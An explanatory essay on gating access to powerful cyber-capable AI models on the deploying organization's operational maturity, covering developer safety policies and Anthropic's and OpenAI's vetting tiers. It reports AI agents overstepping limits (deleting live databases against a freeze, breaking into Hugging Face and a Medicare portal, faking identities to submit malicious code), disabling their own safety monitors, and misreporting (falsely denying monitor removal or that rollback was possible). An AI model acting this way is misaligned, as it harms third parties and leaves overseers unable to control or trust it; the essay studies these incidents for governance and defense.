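# Gating access to powerful AI on the deploying organization's operational maturity

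## What does it mean to make access depend on the deployer?

Deployer gating means deciding who may use a powerful AI model by looking at the organization that will run it. The company that built the model examines how the applicant operates, including who can log in, who supervises the work, and what happens when something goes wrong. The older and more common practice is capability gating, in which a company tests what the model can do and uses the results to set the terms of release. Those terms are largely the same for every customer. AI companies began to apply deployer gating in earnest in 2026, chiefly to models unusually skilled in cybersecurity or biology.

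Suppose two organizations, each with about 4,000 staff, apply for access to the same model, which is very good at finding flaws in software. A hospital network wants to check the code in its infusion pumps and patient records. Each engineer who will use the model has a personal login, and two named supervisors review its findings before anyone acts on them. The network logs every session and twice a year rehearses what it would do if the model damaged a live system. A medical software firm wants to check its own products, but everyone there uses the same access key, which is kept in a shared document, and nobody knows how many people have copied it. Under capability gating, both applicants get the same answer because the model and its test results are the same. Under deployer gating, the hospital network gets the model, while the firm has to wait or use a more restricted version until the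 firm changes its practices.

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides who may use it. A deployer is an organization that uses the model in its own operations or products, as the hospital network and the software firm would. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds two more roles: the end user who types the requests, and the person who retrains the model or builds tools around it. Ansari also points out that the main legal thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, so they target the trained model, regardless of who later runs it.

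Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer builds into a model or puts around it. They are hard to design for cybersecurity and biology because harmful requests in these fields often look the same as harmless ones. For example, an engineer who will repair an infusion pump and an extortionist could both send the same request to find the pump's flaw. Abilities that are useful for both legitimate and harmful ends are usually called dual-use.

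### Capability thresholds as a release rule

Most leading developers have published a safety policy that ties release to what their models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve such policies. One element they share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds new protections.

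The rule is conditional, and it was clearest in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic could release a model if its abilities lay far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise, the company first had to put in place stronger protections, called ASL-3, and assess the model again. The current version, 3.4 (2026), is looser. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. The policy still has thresholds, including one for a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections that include filters on requests and answers, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the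 filters.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, works in much the same way. DeepMind considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of the framework's listed levels. If the model reaches a level for misuse, release becomes acceptable once DeepMind judges that its protections have reduced the remaining risk enough. In making that judgement, DeepMind may consider how many people will have the model and what rival models already offer.

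OpenAI uses two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards of that standard even while it is still in development. In cybersecurity a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

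1. it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help;
2. it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

The rule has had one full trial at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that Astra met the definition, the first of the company's models to do so. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold had led to extra protections rather than a ban. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and trained it to refuse more requests. On tests that try to trick a model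 into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even with the broad release, only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. OpenAI planned to extend advanced use later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also set the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. So a developer that starts with a capability rule ends up having to choose between customers. Anthropic does so with its trusted users, and Google DeepMind lists user verification as a possible safeguard. The capability threshold doesn't help with that choice, because a test score describes the model and stays the same whether the hospital network or the software firm has access.

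### The parts of operational maturity

A measure of operational maturity would help, meaning how reliably an organization's routines control access, supervise use, catch errors and respond to incidents. The word "maturity" comes from the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the late 1980s to help the US Department of Defense judge the firms that wrote its software. The model placed each supplier on one of five levels, from "initial", where success depended on individual effort, to "optimizing", where the supplier measured its own processes and kept improving them.

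An outside examiner would find it hard to verify a single grade for operational maturity, and easier to check specific controls one by one. Developers already use most of these controls to protect their own models from theft and to contain models under test. A hospital that uses a model over the internet has less to guard, so it wouldn't need controls as strict, but the developers' versions give a fair idea of what a checkable control looks like.

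- Access control means that each user has a personal login, with no more permission than the job requires, and loses it on leaving. Among the plans from 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page is a rule for its own staff: access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is temporary and requires a hardware key, a stated reason and an employee's approval.
- Staff vetting covers the people behind the logins. Google DeepMind gives as examples background checks and identity verification for personnel with sensitive access, and a dedicated team for insider risk.
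- Human oversight requires someone competent to judge the model's work, with the time to do it and the authority to stop it. Some safeguards depend on such a person. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, and the review is worth only as much as the reviewer.
- Logging is useful when each entry leads back to a person and someone reads the entries. An examiner can pick a session at random and ask who ran it and why.
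- Change control means that somebody reviews a change before it takes effect. For a deployer the important changes are connecting the model to a new system and widening what it may do without approval.
- Incident response is the plan for when things go wrong, and the rehearsal of it. OpenAI's own rule, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), has the right shape. When monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. It has a deadline, people to call and a default action, so an outsider could test it with a drill.
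- Last, a named person answers for all of this. Anthropic made a commitment of the kind about itself when it first published its scaling policy, promising to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

These parts depend on one another. The software firm's one apparent fault, its shared key, undermines most of them. The firm may vet its employees and still not know whether the person using the model is an employee. Its log records everyone's activity under a single user. To shut one person out, the firm has to replace the key for everyone, which is inconvenient and so tends not to happen.

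Some parts are also much easier for an outsider to check than others. Confirming that people have individual logins takes an afternoon. It is much harder to find out whether two supervisors really read what they approve, and a written policy saying that they do is weak evidence. Any audit standard would face this difficulty.

### Four questions for an applicant

A developer can ask an organization that wants access who it is, what it wants the model for, how well it is run, and what happened when it last had access. Each question calls for different evidence. The developer can confirm who the applicant is from company records and identity documents. For the applicant's purpose, the developer relies mostly on what the applicant says, checked against what such an organization would plausibly need. The developer judges how well the applicant is run by the seven controls, and the applicant's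 history with the model, or a similar one, shows how well those controls worked in practice.

Early plans for trusted access covered identity and purpose. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described a tiered system in which it would weigh a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and would relax some safeguards for partners that passed. "Trustworthiness" could include how a partner runs its systems, but Anthropic named no operational controls that a partner had to have. By August 2026, OpenAI had partly addressed operations by committing to give the outside organizations that test its models a set of recommended security controls for the riskier work. These controls were recommendations rather than requirements, and they applied only to testers, a small and specialized group of customers. Developers now require more than this for restricted cyber models.

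The software firm shows why checking a customer's identity and purpose is not enough. It has traded for twelve years, hospitals know it, and its directors have nothing to hide. It wants to find the flaws in its own products, so it rightly passes both checks. In March a contractor leaves with the firm's key in a file on his laptop, and in May somebody uses it to look for a way into a hospital's records system. The developer's monitoring flags the account and its staff call the firm, but nobody there can say who is using the key or even whether it is a colleague. The developer can either cut off the whole firm, including the people doing useful work, or let the intruder continue. Asking how the firm manages its keys would have revealed the problem before the contract began.

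A record of past access is useful evidence because it shows what an organization did, not what it promises. But new applicants have no record, and a clean record means little if the organization has no way of noticing trouble. Had the intruder been more careful, the firm would have reported a year without incidents in good faith, while the hospital network, which logs everything and reads the logs, would probably have had several small ones to report. A developer that counted incidents and ignored the routines for detecting them would therefore prefer the firm, even though the hospital network is better at noticing problems.

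### Structured access and tiers of capability

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that a developer should control who uses a model, and how. At the time, developers worried about misuse mainly debated whether to publish the model itself, the code, a description, or nothing. Shevlane considered this too narrow, because software is a tool as well as a piece of information, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers use it remotely. It can then monitor their use, change the rules and withdraw access, which it can't do once it has given away a copy.

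Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute for checking who gets access. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its developers worried about offensive output. People either could not use the model or found replacement code online and had full use of it. Shevlane allows that those who took the trouble to find the code may have been more responsible on average, which would make the missing code an accidental, though very poor, test of the user.

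Two points in Shevlane's account lead toward deployer gating. The first is the aim of preventing harmful use "whether intentional or unintentional". An organization's routines matter most for unintentional harm, because an honest statement of purpose does nothing to prevent it. The second is the distinction between controls inside the software and procedural controls, which govern how a customer gets access to it. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could leave the medicine in and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. With OpenAI's GPT-3, the early case Shevlane discusses, the procedural controls dealt mostly with purposes. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane mentions tiered access for different types of actors, but only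 in passing.

The customer's conduct still matters when the developer hosts the model. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Those fifteen are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

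Some current proposals keep the tiers but give the decision to someone other than the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers, with access narrowing as capability and risk rise. The learning tier would be open to nearly everyone. The exploration tier would allow research and development under registration and usage controls that tighten as capability rises. The frontier tier would be open only to vetted organizations. A regulator would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. It would then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a modest declared purpose could not move a powerful system to a lower tier.

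This is a more careful form of capability gating, with a public body in charge. All four criteria describe the AI system, and even the incident history a regulator would consult is the system's, not the customer's. Toh and Jain do list "organizational responsibility" among the grounds for access to the frontier tier, but the criteria for assigning tiers don't measure it. A regulator could use them to put the flaw-finding model in the top tier with some confidence, but would still need another way to distinguish the hospital network from the software firm.

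## Does the danger depend on who runs the model?

Telling the hospital network from the software firm is worth the trouble only if the difference between them changes how much harm the model is likely to do. The case for deployer gating rests on four premises:

1. The same model causes different expected harm in different organizations. (Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.)
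2. Most of that difference comes from the organizations' processes.
3. An outsider can observe those processes before granting access.
4. Observing them costs less than the harm it avoids.

Premises 3 and 4 matter only if the first two hold. Premise 3 depends on whether audits can detect more than good paperwork, and premise 4 depends on how the downsides compare.

Few people would dispute premise 1. A model connected to live infusion pumps can hurt patients, while the same model working on a copy of the pump's code in a laboratory can't hurt them directly. But that difference comes from what the model is connected to, and it can count against premise 2. The hospital network is better run than the software firm, yet a single failure there may still do more damage. Gating on operational maturity makes sense only if routines change the outcome among organizations that use the same model for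 similar work.

An organization's routines might affect four main routes to harm. An outsider may obtain someone's credentials, or a staff member may abuse legitimate access. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself using other software, may make a mistake in a live system. Or people may act on output that nobody has checked.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at attacking software. In testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered it for defensive work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organizations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos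 AI model* (2026). On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without authorization. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, by which time the group had been using the model regularly.

The group got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. A contractor's employee appears to have helped, so the case is partly one of insider access. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The group reportedly described itself as curious and carried out no attacks.

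The model was the same whichever company's systems people used to reach it. The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls, which fits premise 2. The case is weaker evidence about harm, because there are no reports that anyone was harmed. It also shows that a gate built only for customers can miss this kind of failure. The weak point was apparently a supplier to Anthropic, which could have examined every partner without checking that supplier.

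In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable and said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. As a hypothetical example of why headcount matters, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of leaking the model, through carelessness or on purpose, independently of everyone else. With 3,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000, or about 78%. Vetting and training that halve each person's risk would reduce this to 53%. Giving access only to the 300 people who need it, with each person's risk unchanged, would reduce it to 14%. So deleting spare accounts may do more good than careful vetting, and a large organization can be a bigger risk than a small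 one even if it takes more care.

Some leaks will happen anyway. How long an intruder stays then depends on whether each person has their own login and whether someone reads the logs carefully. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) urged developers to be ready to act after release, for example by blocking particular users or limiting how often people use the model. The software firm's developer can't block just one user there, because everyone shares a key.

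Exposed credentials have also become more dangerous because AI agents can now find and use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the same incident, an agent used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

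An insider who uses the model only for assigned work is harder to stop. An engineer at the hospital network might look for flaws in a pump at her supervisor's request, then sell one she finds. She uses her own login, and nothing in the log looks odd. Reviewing her findings won't help much either, since the hospital asked for them. The network can limit how many devices she may examine, and if the flaw turns up in an attack, it can work out who had seen it. This may deter her and will help investigators, but it won't prevent the sale.

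### Mistakes in live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes and an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025).

Nothing in Lemkin's set-up would have stopped the agent if it disobeyed. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had permission to change live data. An organization with ordinary change control would keep a separate database for development and give the agent no credentials for the live one, so a forbidden command would fail.

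But Lemkin was one man testing a product that did not keep development and live databases apart. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate the databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without acting. This complicates the case for deployer gating, because one change by the supplier protected careful and careless customers alike without Replit having to examine any of them.

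A later accident hit PocketOS, a start-up that sells software to car rental firms. It was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a version of a system kept for testing). The agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Within nine seconds it had deleted the live database and the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, during which the rental firms had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until its hosting company, Railway, recovered the data two days later.

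People disagree about who was at fault. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, mostly blames Railway, which let a program delete a volume without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab points out that the request carried valid credentials, which the agent had found on the user's machine. Many people on X suggested that the user was as much to blame as the tools.

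Each of these views is partly right. Crane later called for credentials with adjustable permissions, which suggests that Railway did not offer them and that PocketOS could not have limited what the stored credential allowed. But PocketOS could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach, which would have prevented the deletion, and kept a recent backup with another company, which would have shortened the outage.

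Computing notes that Opus 4.6 was well regarded and Cursor widely used, so PocketOS could not have avoided the trouble just by choosing a more reputable product. Many other companies were presumably using the same two products, with the same tendency to guess. Whether a wrong guess destroyed anything depended on what the agent could reach. The PocketOS case supports premise 2 better than the Mythos leak does, because damage actually occurred and there is a plausible account of how ordinary routines would have prevented it. It doesn't show how large the effect is. Measuring that would require counting accidents among all users of the same tools and comparing the well-run organizations with the rest.

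### Output that nobody checks

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he had since learned.

A similar incident occurred inside OpenAI on 6 October 2026. While moving a program to a new set-up, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the program's safety monitor so that the code would match another project. It then told the programmer it had not removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A reviewer who had read only the agent's summary would have approved the change. The useful routine is to compare the code before and after the change, which takes longer and needs someone who can read code.

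Organizations short of reviewers may hand reviewing to another model, but then they have a second set of outputs to check. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. An automated grader, a model that scores another model's work, did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In another case, the grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

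There is less evidence on harm from unchecked output than on live accidents, because people notice a deleted database within minutes but may never discover an error that nobody checks for. The documented cases are only the ones somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to how often unchecked output does harm or how much of that harm a better-run organization would catch.

### Developers as deployers

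Developers also use their own models for research, testing and writing code. They have money, security staff and more experience with AI than any customer, so they would be the safest deployers if technical sophistication were a good proxy for safety.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

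OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the delay, although investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

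The delay was not unusual. OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. Forlini found that most dated from May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them only months later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

In October, OpenAI agents disabled their own safety monitoring. Three days before the Astra agent removed its monitor, another agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat app, and it treated this as a reason to turn off the alerts. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said it had no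 satisfying explanation and was still working out whether the agents had been overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

Organizations other than OpenAI have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had reached the real systems of three organizations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). Expert outside testers have had incidents too. During a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). AI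 agents also reportedly got into Anthropic's ordinary business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

OpenAI's repairs suggest that processes matter at least as much as premise 2 supposes, even though organizations with so much expertise still failed. After the summer's incidents, the company blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security controls and extended its monitoring to all such work. It also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). These are ordinary routines, and OpenAI had not fully applied them when the agents misbehaved. It had published both October cases by October 20, at most 17 days after they happened. That was much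 faster than in June, though the October cases happened inside the company, where they should be easier to notice.

Anthropic's review of about 481 million transcripts allows a rough comparison between set-ups. The company identified four security evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This suggests a difference in how carefully people built the tests, though the pattern would be much less surprising if the partner had built most of Anthropic's security evaluations.

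Developers run far more agents than a hospital does, often with fewer safeguards, and they searched old records for incidents, which few organizations do, so their incidents don't show that they are worse run than their customers. The incidents do show that an applicant's expertise and reputation tell a developer little about whether it monitors its agents. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if a leading lab can't see in real time what its own agent is doing to someone else's system, other organizations should assume that they can't either, unless they have monitoring built for the purpose. A developer could ask applicants whether they have such monitoring. After October, it should also ask whether an agent can turn the monitoring off.

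### Accidents, leaks and deliberate misuse

All of these cases involve organizations that wanted to avoid harm. A criminal group that sells stolen data from behind a respectable company may intend harm and still be very well run. It has good reason to give each member a personal login, keep its secrets and watch its agents closely, because a leak could send its members to prison. If such a group got the flaw-finding model, these routines would make it more effective than a badly run gang, which might delete its own database by mistake.

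When the organization itself deliberately misuses the model, premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails. The danger depends greatly on who runs the model because it depends on what they intend to do, and operational maturity can make it worse. The developer has to rely on checks of identity and purpose and on its own monitoring, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that advanced attackers may evade that monitoring. Operational routines help somewhat against a rogue employee in an honest organization, mainly by limiting what one person can access and making that access easier to trace.

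Both premises hold fairly well for leaked access, if "organization" includes every vendor and contractor who can use the model. The number of people with access may matter as much as how well anyone supervises them, but limiting that number is itself a routine a developer can require.

Accidents are the best support for premise 2. The same agent can make the same mistake in two companies and destroy a live database in only one of them, because only that company left the credentials where the agent could use them. But some of the difference comes from the supplier's design. Where a developer or platform can fix a danger for everyone, as Replit did, it should do so before assessing customers. Gating deployers is most useful for safeguards the supplier can't provide from outside, such as deciding which employees need access, keeping backups with another company, or having someone read a change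 before it goes live.

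## What must an organization show to get restricted cyber models?

AI developers asked customers about some of these safeguards well before 2026. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it reviewed each product customers built on the model before launch. It judged the product's purpose, as Shevlane describes, but also asked how the product would run: whether a person would check the text before it went out, how much each user could generate, and how the customer would notice misuse. OpenAI ended the waiting list for access in November 2021 and the review itself in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible.

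Under a policy called Limited Access, Microsoft required customers to register before using the OpenAI models it sold through its Azure cloud. Applicants gave their company details, stated their intended uses and accepted conditions, but the form gave Microsoft little information about how they ran their systems. Microsoft later dropped registration for ordinary use, though customers still needed approval to loosen the content filters or switch off human review of flagged requests. The programmes of 2026 work in much the same way. Most customers can use the ordinary model, and providers vet those who want a less restricted one.

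### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. In June the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) mentions "strict security control requirements" for Glasswing but doesn't list them. The best public guide to them is probably the set of requirements for the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into that tier without a new approval for current models.

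The Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October and now has three. Any customer can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code or patch known flaws, but filters may block riskier work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Approved customers get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser filters for cybersecurity only, so the biology filters stay in place. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

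The tiers follow a distinction between defending systems and attacking them with permission. A penetration tester attacks a system at its owner's request to find the weak points. A red team does this while imitating a real attacker, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms for each tier:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
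|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, sorting and confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
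| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Other evidence | Verified identity, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of standing as a testing firm | Also authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
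| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An API key is a string of characters that a program presents instead of logging in, and anyone with a copy can use it. Phishing-resistant login relies on a credential that works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture it. Outbound network controls restrict which outside systems a computer can contact. They help against both intruders and AI agents that act outside their assigned task.

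From 15 December 2026, members of Defense Access will need phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier. It recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's own identity system confirms a program's identity and the program receives a short-lived credential.

Under the present rule, the medical software firm would have to replace its shared key every week, so the key on the contractor's laptop would have stopped working long before May. But somebody would paste each new key into the same shared document, and the log would still show a single user. The change would eliminate the keys, which are the firm's easiest way to share access. Several people could still use one login, but that takes more effort and is harder to do by accident.

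The documents that Red Team applicants must supply depend on the kind of applicant. An in-house red team must show that its organization has a security programme. As proof, Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security), or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether controls worked over a period. It also accepts a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, if it has run for at least 12 months. The team must also give its name, lead and approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through professional certifications, public work or a redacted report of a past test. Government red teams supply the same things except for proof of the security programme.

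A firm that sells penetration tests has to show much less. It needs only one item from a short list, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and some recent evidence of client work. An accreditation may involve an outside review of how the firm operates, but a CVE credit shows only that the firm can find flaws. If a firm qualifies through a CVE credit, nearly everything Anthropic learns about its routines comes from the firm's own attestation.

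Specialized Access is meant for very few organizations, and Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to use Defense Access instead.

Members of all three tiers must let Anthropic retain their usage data to look for misuse. By default, Anthropic staff may review what its automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models need not allow retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a scheme that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. An exempt customer's own logs matter more than other customers' logs because Anthropic has fewer records to consult if something goes wrong.

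Approval covers security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. To serve customers, a member needs separate approval for each service or product, and that approval takes about a week. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the member's staff run the model, review the results and give customers only the finished work. It also accepts products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but only at the Defense level and with data retention on. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own requests. Applicants name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. In October, Anthropic also required managed services to confirm six security commitments.

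The reasoning behind these rules is that direct access to the model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who receives only a patch has much less to misuse. Anthropic used the same reasoning in August when it let Claude Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. The tool returns findings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch. Because the output was limited, Anthropic needed to know less about the customer. An organization that only wants its own code checked may not need direct access to a restricted model.

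An organization with good routines can still be refused. In October, Anthropic gave reasons for refusing an applicant, including that its main business isn't defensive, that Anthropic can't verify its identity, and that it works in a country where someone might compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Before it introduced the tiers, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the current rules, a refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

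### OpenAI's Daybreak

*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first 17 participants in OpenAI's programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest were technology and security companies. In August OpenAI created two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By November its application form was titled *Request Daybreak Access*, although some help pages still mentioned the old name.

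Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and, with a few exceptions, is open only to organizations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. So for the most dangerous requests, the vetting for Red is nearly all the vetting that matters. OpenAI has since restricted more to Red, and its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue.

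An organization starts by submitting an intake form, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the contact on the form to confirm that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability, and decides whether to approve the organization for Blue, Red, both or neither. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Reviewers may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and planned defensive work. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen security for others, which has little to do with how well the applicant is run.

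Even after an organization is approved, Daybreak stays off until someone there with the right permissions turns it on for particular people or a particular project. Organizations with Red must enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through the company's own identity system. The strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval, and by default it accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that teams name who will run the first task and who will review it.

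The legal terms are more demanding than the form. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of the form, includes the terms that applied in August 2026, in English. The customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects" and must tell OpenAI in writing when anything material changes. Giving a false answer or failing to report such a change is a material breach. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need, and must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has misused its credentials.

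The customer is also responsible for all activity under its credentials, and it indemnifies OpenAI. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party then makes OpenAI pay, the customer covers the cost. Business contracts usually cap what a customer can owe, but OpenAI removes the cap here. Only government bodies that can't lawfully agree to this clause are excused from it. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security.

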